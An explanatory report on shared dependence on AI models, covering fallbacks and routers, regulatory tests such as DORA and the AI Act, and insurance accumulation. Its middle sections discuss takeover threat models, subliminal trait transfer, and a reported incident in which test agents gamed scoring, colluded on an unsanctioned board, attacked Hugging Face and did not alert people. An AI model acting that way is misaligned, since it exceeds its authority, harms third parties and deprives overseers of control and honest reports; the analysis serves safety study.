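A router is software that sends each request to one of several models and can try another when the first does not answer. It is probably the best protection available against a short outage, because it can switch models within seconds without anyone having to notice the fault. It works well for tasks where models are nearly interchangeable, such as summarising a document for someone who will read it anyway.

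A router that switches between models helps less with tasks that depend on one model's behaviour. Gartner recommends that companies choose a fallback for each kind of work themselves, and pause any work that cannot tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. Some tasks may have to "fail back" to people because only the best model could do them. The router also has to notify staff when it switches models. Otherwise, doctors who have learned one model's usual mistakes will keep looking for those instead of the new model's.

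Automatic routers can also make the shortage worse. If thousands of them send their requests to the same second provider within a minute, that provider may fail too. A router can reduce this risk by delaying work that can wait. Routers are also a shared dependency, as users of the compromised LiteLLM library found, so an organisation needs a way to reach at least one model without its router.

### Downloaded weights

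Downloaded weights keep working when a provider fails or withdraws its model. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Michael Pelosi of Cohere, an AI company that competes with Anthropic, defines sovereignty in AI as being the only one with access to the "off switch". Downloaded weights come closest to giving an organisation that control.

The organisation still needs computers to run its fallback models. If it plans to rent them in an emergency, it will be looking at the same time as everyone else affected, possibly from the cloud company whose failure caused the emergency. If it buys them, they will sit idle most of the time unless it has other work for them. A fallback model may also need more computing than the model it replaces. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so a cheap model can still need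 a lot of hardware.

A government can restrict the use of an open-weight model even though downloaded copies cannot be recalled. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who recommend that Britain run leading models locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They also warn that open-weight models are only a partial safeguard. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models, and if it persuaded its allies to do the same, a country's main supply and its fallback would both depend on one government. A clinic that had already downloaded such a model could keep running it, but it might be breaking the law and would get no more corrections from the developer.

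The most realistic use of downloaded weights may be to run a small model that covers only the urgent part of the work. The ambulance service needs a backup that can rank calls tolerably well for a few days on machines in its own building, and that backup doesn't have to write reports or answer general questions.

### Testing a fallback

The simplest test is to switch off the main model for one task on an ordinary working day and measure how long the work takes to return to an acceptable standard, including the time spent checking the backup's answers. The staff who would be on duty if the model were lost should also do the task without any model for a while. Anthropic received its order on a Friday evening, when a company's best engineers may have gone home.

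A cheaper supplement is to continuously send a small share of normal work, perhaps 5%, to the backup. This keeps its prompts and data agreements up to date and shows where its answers differ from the main model's. For work where a wrong answer could hurt someone, the backup can process copies of real cases while staff act only on the main model's answers.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that fails one time in ten still has about a 35% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Drills are more informative when they vary, for example by removing the cloud company one month and the router the next. One should last several days, since an hour-long drill won't reveal the effects of staff fatigue and growing backlogs.

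A drill by one organisation cannot test whether a fallback provider has capacity for every organisation that would need it. One hospital that moves its triage to a second provider for an afternoon adds almost nothing to that provider's load, so the drill would succeed at each of 100 hospitals in turn, even though the provider might have room for only 25 at once. The health ministry could organise a joint drill, but moving every hospital at the same time would be risky. A safer method is to ask each hospital which provider its fallback uses, add up the work that would arrive there at the busiest hour if the main model disappeared, and ask that provider in writing how much of the work the reserved capacity would cover.

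## Many copies of one misaligned model

Fallback contracts and drills only work if people can replace a model once they decide to. People can usually do this when a model is down, faulty or withdrawn, but they may not be able to replace a capable AI system that acts to keep itself running. If hundreds of organisations used copies of such a system, people might lose control of all the copies at about the same time.

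A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A model has a "goal" here if it tends to act to bring about some result in many different situations, whether or not it has wishes or experiences. Training can produce unintended goals because developers reward what they can measure. A model rewarded for high test scores may learn to get them by any means available, and people may not notice until it has a chance to cheat.

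Writers on AI safety use "first critical try" to mean the first time AI systems have to behave well because nobody could undo a failure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warned in 2024 that the phrase can mislead. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but poison is too unlikely to worry about. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the Moon landing, after practising where mistakes did less harm. A first critical try is therefore alarming only if misalignment is reasonably likely and practice cannot reveal it. Practice might not reveal it if a misaligned model behaves well for as long as people can correct it.

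### Failures that people could not reverse

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how society might reach such a point in *What failure looks like* (2019). Companies and governments gradually hand more work to AI systems that nobody fully understands. Training favours systems that score well, and one way to score well is to seek influence while doing whatever the trainers reward, so some of the deployed systems seek influence. At first they do their jobs, because people correct or replace systems that misbehave. A few fail openly, people repair them, and automation continues.

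In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". An influence-seeking system then has less reason to follow existing rules, because it may gain more from a breakdown. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could start a series of failures just when people most need the systems. In the hospital region, there would be no spare capacity left and no alternative to switch to. Christiano's post describes what failure would look like, but he said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

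One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make it likely. Another reader replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement to do so. The commanders were in similar positions and reacted similarly to the same opportunity. Copies of one model would be more alike than the commanders were, so the objection is weaker for them than for a varied group of systems.

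### Whether copies are aligned or misaligned together

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another, especially in whether they were aligned. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. Rivals that do train their own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use existing models to help build new ones, and the new models may inherit their goals.

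Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist at the same time, so people could not count on good AI systems to restrain bad ones. He also concluded that misaligned copies would cooperate easily, and that there might be no early warning, because a deceptive model could wait until all its copies were able to act together. He therefore considered it crucial to make the first advanced system safe.

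One critic of Hubinger's argument agreed that developers would use similar algorithms but pointed out that they would fine-tune them on different data for different tasks, and thought that alignment would depend heavily on this fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does, without changing whether it is trying to do what people want.

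The same critic doubted that similarity would guarantee cooperation. People are very similar and still fail to reach agreements, and even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself, as two identical misers would. Hubinger expected AI systems to be much more similar to each other than people are.

They also disagreed about warnings. The critic listed several ways people might find out in time: an incompetent model might try to deceive them and get caught, a model about to be replaced might gamble on a poor plan, or researchers might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. None of these seemed to depend much on whether the models were similar. Hubinger replied that a joint attempt would be harder to bungle, and that a model would have less reason to gamble if it expected its replacement to share its goals.

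### Carlsmith's four cases

Carlsmith distinguished four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to copies of one model.

| Situation | What would have to happen | Effect of shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Little direct effect, because the danger depends on how powerful a single system is |
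| Several AIs could take over by coordinating | They all try, and they have a way to coordinate | More likely, because copies would tend to have compatible goals and could predict one another |
| Several AIs could disempower people without coordinating, within a short period | Many seek power within, say, a few days | More likely, because one event could trigger the same behaviour in every copy |
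| Several AIs could disempower people without coordinating, over a long period | Many seek power over months or years, and people fail to correct them | Mixed, because every copy is liable to do it but people have time to correct the shared weights |

Carlsmith thought people should aim never to let a single AI become powerful enough to take over, and that this might be achievable. Preventing a group of AIs from having that power is harder, because people may need some AI systems to defend them against others, and the defenders could join the systems they are supposed to restrain. Blocking communication between AI systems would help, but Carlsmith expected this to become difficult once the systems were much more capable than people.

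AI systems can act separately at about the same time even if their communication is blocked. Suppose copies of one model sort patients in 100 hospitals, and the model follows instructions only while staff can overrule it. If an epidemic overwhelmed staff everywhere, every copy could stop cooperating in the same week without communicating. Carlsmith gives war and natural disaster as examples of events that could change the incentives of many systems at once. A visible attempt by one AI to resist human control could do the same.

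People have more chances to respond when failures are spread over a long period. If one system misbehaves in one country and another does so elsewhere six months later, people have had six months to contain the first and look for the same fault in the rest. If the systems are copies of one model, people know which ones to check.

The main protection against sudden correlated action is to limit how many critical jobs copies of one model hold and what each copy can do without approval. Both limits cost money, and they mostly benefit others rather than the organisations that adopt them. Limiting the number of jobs helps only if the models doing the other critical jobs would not misbehave in the same circumstances.

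### Traits that pass between models

Identical copies of a model share any dispositions that come from its weights. It is less clear whether those dispositions carry over when developers adapt the model or train a new one on its output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

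*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

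Whether a trait passes between models seems to depend heavily on their sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no sign that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers passed in either direction between two unrelated open-weight models, OLMo and Qwen. For example, Qwen named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred tigers, and 2.6% afterwards. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can also pass from a model that only scores another model's answers during training, but they did not detect this when the scoring model had a different base.

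Even when models share a base, the effect is unreliable. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed that the effect exists but found essentially none in the Ministral family of models. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

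Whether the trait appeared also depended on the context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard opening instructions in place. With the best size of add-on, 50% of the model's answers mentioned wolves when it had those instructions, but only 13% did when it had none, although the weights were the same. Two companies could therefore run identical copies with different instructions and see a trait in only one. An inspector who tested the model only with its standard instructions could miss a trait that appears in use.

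Traits may also weaken over generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven traits either faded or held steady as successive models learned from their predecessors' output. But it also cites a finding that ordinary text, unlike lists of numbers, can carry a trait between models with different designs. Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a goal that affects everything a model does might spread differently. The results support Hubinger's expectation that models with a common ancestor can share dispositions, but they do not suggest that every descendant will.

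### Hundreds of agents joining one attack

The best evidence about how copies of a model behave comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and used an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to take part in an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

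Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they worked together to find ways to cheat. METR used AI tools to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. This supports Hubinger's prediction that similar systems would cooperate easily, although METR also found duplicated work and conflicts between agents.

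Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but the doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided actions that it judged especially harmful. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did so.

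The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a shared disposition than it looks, because the agents were in contact. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and "peers doing it". METR's figures therefore cannot show how many of the agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The agents on the board were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, and most agents that found the board had impossible tasks. Agents with the same weights but solvable tasks had less reason to cheat.

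The agents did not all run the same model, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. The agent that refused was probably a copy of the internal model, since most of the agents were. If so, copies of one model can differ in whether they join in, contrary to the simplest reading of Hubinger's argument. However, one refusal among hundreds would not have protected Hugging Face.

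The incident was also a warning of the kind that Hubinger thought might never come, because the agents did not wait until success was certain. But they were trying to pass a test, and METR saw little sign that they were trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scoring system. A model with longer-term aims might have more reason to wait.

Readers on LessWrong criticised the limits on the inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The inquiry covered only the week from 7 to 13 July, did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and had no access to the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR marked the places where this mattered. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One AI analyst described a deceptive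 act without making the deception clear. METR found no evidence that the analyst did this on purpose, but the case illustrates why copies of a model may not supervise one another reliably. A different company's model would be a better supervisor, though rival models can share factual errors and might also share sympathies.

### Whether safety methods fail together

Models with different weights can still behave alike. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. One possible reason is that the companies use similar methods to align their models.

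*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. Extra methods help little if they fail together. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, but always at the same time, are worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai then checked seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as models colluding or learning to behave well only during training. Three of the methods are easy to add to current model development: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They judged training on human ratings vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two methods vulnerable to the same five plus collusion.

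They found more variety among other methods. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly. They judged that dangerous generalisation from training was the only condition that would defeat both. They recommended research on combining the two, but knew of no leading model whose developers had used debate in training.

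Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about each method rather than on experiments. It is also inconsistent in places. Their summary table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and other checks on finished models, which might catch problems that training misses. Two methods that share a weakness also do not necessarily fail on the same model. Still, if rival developers rely mainly on the three cheap methods, a society that buys from five of them has less protection against misalignment than one might expect from having five suppliers.

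### One model or several

A further drawback of using several models is that at least one is more likely to be misaligned. Suppose society gives five crucial jobs to AI and every model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Society can use one model for all five jobs or a different model for each. In the last column of the table, half of each model's risk comes from a cause common to all five, such as a flawed training method.

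| Jobs that misaligned models must hold to do irreversible harm | One model for all five jobs | Five unrelated models | Five models with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| At least two | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| At least three | 10% | 0.9% | 5% |
| All five | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |

If one misaligned system could do irreversible harm alone, using five models instead of one makes the danger about three or four times greater. Using different models helps substantially only when several systems would have to misbehave to cause harm, and much of that benefit is lost if their misalignment has a common cause. The table assumes that all misaligned models would work together. Models from different developers might have conflicting goals, which would make them less dangerous together than copies of one model.

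Inspectors can examine a single model more thoroughly than several. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and people put more work into each. Suppose that inspectors have 100 weeks and that each week spent on a misaligned model has a 2% chance of exposing it. With one model, the chance that it is misaligned and passes inspection falls from 10% to 1.3%. With five unrelated models, inspectors can spend only 20 weeks on each. The chance is then 29% that at least one misaligned model passes, 3.9% that at least two do, and 0.3% that at least three do, so using five models is safer only if irreversible harm would take three or more misaligned models. But inspectors need to examine the model in the conditions where organisations use it, as the wolf experiment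 showed, and a mistake in their method would let every copy pass.

A correction can also reach every hosted copy at once. After the July attack, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. It could do this quickly because the model was internal and no customers relied on it. Withdrawing a misaligned model that ran a country's ambulance dispatch, tax offices and hospitals would mean replacing it in all of those services, and a government might hesitate while the evidence of misalignment was still uncertain. Organisations can benefit from a single correction only if they have kept enough spare capacity and working fallbacks to manage without the model.

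### Evidence that would favour each view

Developers could learn more by running isolated copies through a range of situations where they could misbehave. Suppose they run 100 copies in each of ten situations, and 100 of the 1,000 runs go wrong. If ten copies misbehave in each situation, most copies would still be behaving at any given time and people would probably see early failures, which would support Hubinger's critic. If all 100 failures occur in one situation, the copies would seem safe until that situation arose everywhere, as Hubinger feared. The failure rate is 10% in both cases, but the chance that two copies in the same situation both misbehave is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

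A similar experiment could show whether adapted copies diverge. Researchers could plant a harmless but recognisable trait in a model, let several organisations fine-tune it for their own work, and measure how many of the resulting models still have it. If nearly all do, inspecting the original is a good guide to its descendants, and a fault in it endangers all their users. If few do, inspectors have to examine each version. Running the same scenarios on models from rival developers would show whether changing supplier reduces the risk.

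A fall in incidents would be hard to interpret, since models might be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. To find out which, one team could train a model to conceal a known goal and a second team could try to discover it. If the second team usually succeeded, a clean inspection of a widely used model would be good evidence that its copies are safe. If the second team usually failed, people would have to rely on limiting the harm the copies could do.

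## How regulators and insurers test for shared dependence

Limiting the harm that copies of one model could do requires finding out which models are widely shared. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain already do this for technology suppliers, under laws that treat a supplier as critical because many firms rely on it at once. The EU's AI Act takes some account of how many businesses use a model. Insurers have to estimate how many of their customers would claim after a single failure.

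### The EU's test for suppliers to finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 31, which anyone can read on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets four criteria for designating a technology supplier as critical:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the value of their assets
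- how important those firms are to the financial system
- whether they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, either directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier

These criteria cover how widely a supplier is shared and how hard it is to switch to another. They do not cover how likely the supplier is to fail, because the authorities assess what would happen if it did. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, make the designations together.

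*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) set numerical thresholds for most of the criteria. A supplier must meet all of these thresholds before the authorities examine it in depth.

| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Share of firms | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks, use the supplier for critical or important functions |
| Share of assets | Those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
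| Important banks | One bank of global importance, three of national or EU importance, or one of the latter with an especially high score |
| Other important firms | One systemic clearing house, exchange or similar body, or three other systemic firms that are not banks |
| Difficulty of replacement | At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it very hard to move |

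Some widely shared suppliers could fail these tests. A supplier used by 40% of the EU's banks would fall short on assets if those banks held only 8% of bank assets. Read literally, the rules also exclude a supplier whose only customers are banks, because a supplier must serve important firms of other kinds too. DORA itself exempts suppliers that work in only one member state and serve only firms active in that state. According to a recital reproduced in Springlex's *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), such suppliers have limited activities and no cross-border impact. The exemption could still leave out a supplier that every local bank in a small country uses.

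The replacement test can also go wrong in the same way as fallback contracts, because many banks could name the same alternative supplier without knowing whether it could serve them all.

Suppliers that pass go on to a second assessment based on judgement. The authorities consider how badly losing the service would affect its users, how far those users depend on one another, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. Most of the evidence comes from the supplier registers that DORA requires every financial firm to keep.

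### The British test

Under section 312L of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and how many financial firms use the supplier, and of what types.

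The section has no numerical threshold and does not mention how easily firms could replace the supplier, though the Treasury would presumably take that into account. Relying on judgement lets the Treasury include a supplier that has only 9% of the market but serves all the clearing banks. It also makes the Treasury's decisions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024) expects each designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose position changes slowly, but AI use can change faster, as the rapid growth of customer-service spending among Ramp's customers showed. The EU authorities can face a similar delay because they may use data that firms submitted by the end of the previous year.

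### Who is on the lists

The EU authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain's first four designations, covering those three companies and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

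No specialist AI developer was on either list in early December 2026. Google is a partial exception, because it develops the Gemini models and sells them through Google Cloud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reach some customers through the designated cloud companies. A supervisor can ask those companies how they keep the service running, but has no direct authority under these laws over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains, tests or updates a model. If a bank buys directly from either developer, the cloud designation covers only the computers the model runs on.

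Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that AI developers were likely to meet the EU criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation and gives the authorities six months to decide, so a developer that applied immediately could be under supervision by the summer of 2027.

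The list can also miss companies that matter. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) noted that some unlisted suppliers arguably met the criteria, and that a global outage occurred on the day the list came out. The outage, on 18 November 2025, was at Cloudflare, which was not on the list.

### What follows from designation

DORA places most of its duties on financial firms, whether or not their suppliers are on the list. Each firm has to keep its register, report serious incidents, and tell its supervisor about planned contracts for critical functions. It must also have an exit plan for each of these services and test it. Its contracts must give it the right to inspect the supplier and require the supplier to keep the service going during a transition period.

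Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier. This assessment covers just the firm's own contracts, so only the authorities, who have every firm's register of contracts, can see when many firms depend on the same supplier.

Each supplier on the list has one authority as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on how the supplier releases updates and how it avoids becoming a single point of failure. It could therefore recommend that a provider release model updates in stages.

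The overseer has weak powers to enforce its recommendations. It can fine a supplier for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not simply for rejecting one. The fine is at most 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, so the total is at most about 1.8 days' turnover, or 0.5% of a year's. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. If many banks depend on it, such an order could cause the joint failure that the law is meant to prevent.

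The overseer's powers are also limited outside the EU. It can inspect premises there only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. Financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could remain limited.

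In Britain, suppliers designated as critical third parties to the financial system must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The Treasury designates a whole company, but regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. If they oversee Google Cloud's database service but not its AI service, a bank can't rely on the company's designation for assurance about Gemini.

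### The AI Act's count of business users

The EU's AI Act applies to developers directly, whatever industry their customers are in, and gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

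Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model itself: its size, its training data, the computation used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results. The other two concern its reach: the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

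Passing 10,000 business users settles only one of the seven criteria for systemic-risk status, and the Commission still has to weigh the other six. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so an assessor should check these thresholds against the consolidated text before relying on them.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test how they respond to attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). These duties could reveal a dangerous flaw that affects all of a model's users, but they don't require the developer to find out whether hospitals could manage without the model. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 after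 their agents had hacked other firms, although lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reached.

### What American authorities can do

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American banking regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the bank did the work itself. Unlike DORA, the Act has no procedure for designating a supplier as critical on the grounds that many banks use it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place large financial companies and payment systems under stricter supervision, but an AI developer is neither.

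Regulators can learn a good deal by questioning banks. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that regulators were asking about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. Answers from many banks would show which models they had in common, if the banks knew which models they depended on. The government's strongest demonstrated power over a model is to withdraw it, as it did in June 2026, but doing so causes a joint failure among the organisations that depend on that model.

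### One provider under every test

Suppose an AI provider sells its model to four software vendors, which build it into tools for assessing loans. Of 5,000 banks in the EU, 1,500 use one of these tools for lending. Together these 1,500 hold 40% of all bank assets, and one of them is a bank of global importance. A systemic clearing house also uses one of the tools. The provider has about 2,000 registered business customers in the EU, most of which use the model for office work.

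| Test | What the assessor counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, if the registers name the model provider | 30% of banks, 40% of bank assets | Designation is possible if at least 10% of banks would struggle to switch |
| DORA, if the registers name only the vendors | Four vendors with 7.5% of banks each | No company reaches 10% of banks |
| British law, with similar numbers in the UK | No fixed number | The Treasury could designate the provider if it counts as serving the banks |
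| AI Act, business users | About 2,000 | Too few for the presumption of high impact |
| AI Act, training computation | Operations used in training | Presumed high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵, whoever uses the model |

The two DORA rows describe the same banks and the same danger. The law allows the authorities to count indirect reliance and to designate subcontractors, so the outcome depends on whether 1,500 banks know and record which model their vendor uses. Vendors could also make designation unnecessary by each keeping a second model that they had already tested. Most banks could then probably switch quickly, and the provider of the first model might not count as hard to replace. That would be the right result if the concern is an outage, but not necessarily if it is a mistake that both models make.

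British law is less clear about indirect use. Section 312L covers anyone who provides services to financial firms but does not mention subcontractors, so the provider could argue that it serves only the vendors.

The AI Act's test and DORA's could easily give opposite results. If 10,000 florists registered to write newsletters with a model, the AI Act would presume that the model had a high impact on the internal market, even though losing it would do little harm. That presumption would not cover the loan model, despite its role at nearly a third of the EU's banks.

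If 30 of the region's 100 hospitals sorted patients with the same model, they would add nothing to its provider's score under DORA, and the British test would apply only if the provider also served financial firms. When DORA's overseer uses its powers, it has to try to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, but the authorities don't count those customers when they decide whether a supplier is critical.

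Both financial laws are harder to apply to downloaded weights, because they cover companies that provide services. If the 1,500 banks ran the same open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably not be providing them a service and would not appear in their registers. The banks would still share the model's defects. Under the AI Act, the model could still qualify through its training computation, but the count of business users would leave out people who download the weights without registering.

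The financial tests would also miss a weakness that rival providers share. DORA's tests assess each supplier or corporate group separately. Three independent providers that each served a different 9% of banks would all fall below the threshold, but if an attack on one worked on the others, 27% of banks would be exposed. The assessment of shared subcontractors would help if all three rented the same cloud, but not if they had trained their models on the same flawed data.

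### How insurers count one event

Insurers have a financial reason to look for shared dependence. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 AI-related claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about 100 of them, or $10 million, in an average year. It would pay more than about 127 only once in 200 years.

Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same model. Half of their risk is still independent, and the other half comes from a shared failure that happens once in 200 years and affects them all. Each customer is as likely to claim as before, and the insurer's average cost is still $10 million. But the shared failure would bring more than 4,000 claims and cost over $400 million, or 40 years of average claims. Insurers call this accumulation. They limit it for floods and earthquakes by insuring buildings in different places,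 but customers of one AI model can be anywhere and in any industry.

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, has repeatedly warned about this risk. In a white paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, it argued that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, and that existing methods do not model these losses well.

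Gallagher Re's June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, examined how insurers could judge an AI model. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) summarised the firm's argument that developers did not design today's tests for insurers, and that the tests measure performance more than behaviour in real use. Global Reinsurance reported the firm's warning that the tests do not show whether failures would be correlated across many policyholders.

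The report also suggested that testing could make the problem worse, because developers who all try to raise their scores on the same narrow tests may end up with more similar models. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re said this "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems", according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The effect is plausible, and more accurate models do tend to make more similar mistakes, but the report does not show that the tests are the cause. Insurers outside the approved group also cannot test restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

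The same article cites industry estimates that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, presumably Cloudflare, caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. That range is wide even though the outage was over, had lasted only hours and was visible to everyone. The cost of a hidden error in a model would be much harder to estimate.

Many existing policies are silent on AI: they neither explicitly cover nor exclude losses it causes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) lists cyber, professional indemnity, employment, product liability and directors' policies among those affected. An insurer could therefore be exposed to the same model through five kinds of policy without having sold any AI insurance. The article cites research by Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses.

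Insurers have begun to define which AI losses they will cover. According to The Royal Gazette, Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo sell separate policies for AI risks, while Axa XL, Hiscox and Beazley are clarifying existing cover. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products as of May 2026. They found that policies expressly covered some AI losses, excluded some and did not mention others. They considered reliance on a few foundation models to be at the edge of what insurers can cover, and the one truly new problem, because a single event could cause losses at many insurers at once.

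An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for one event. If the insurer in the example set a cap of $50 million, each of the 4,000 customers would get $12,500 instead of $100,000. The cap keeps the insurer solvent but leaves customers with most of the loss when their competitors and suppliers are also in trouble, and an exclusion leaves them with all of it. A business that depends on a popular model should ask its insurer how much it would receive if all the model's other users claimed too.

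Insurers and regulators can reach different conclusions because an insurer cares about its own customers. An insurer that covered 200 local accountants who all used one obscure model would have a serious accumulation of risk, but no regulator would need to worry about it. An insurer with two customers among the 1,500 banks would have little exposure to the loan model, however important the model was to Europe's banks.

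### The case against designation

Designated suppliers have to spend money preparing for inspections, answering requests for documents and perhaps setting up an EU subsidiary. DORA also makes them pay for their own oversight. Customers will probably bear some of these costs. The Treasury says it expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, which limits the total cost. It also asks the regulators to recommend removing companies that no longer need to be on the list.

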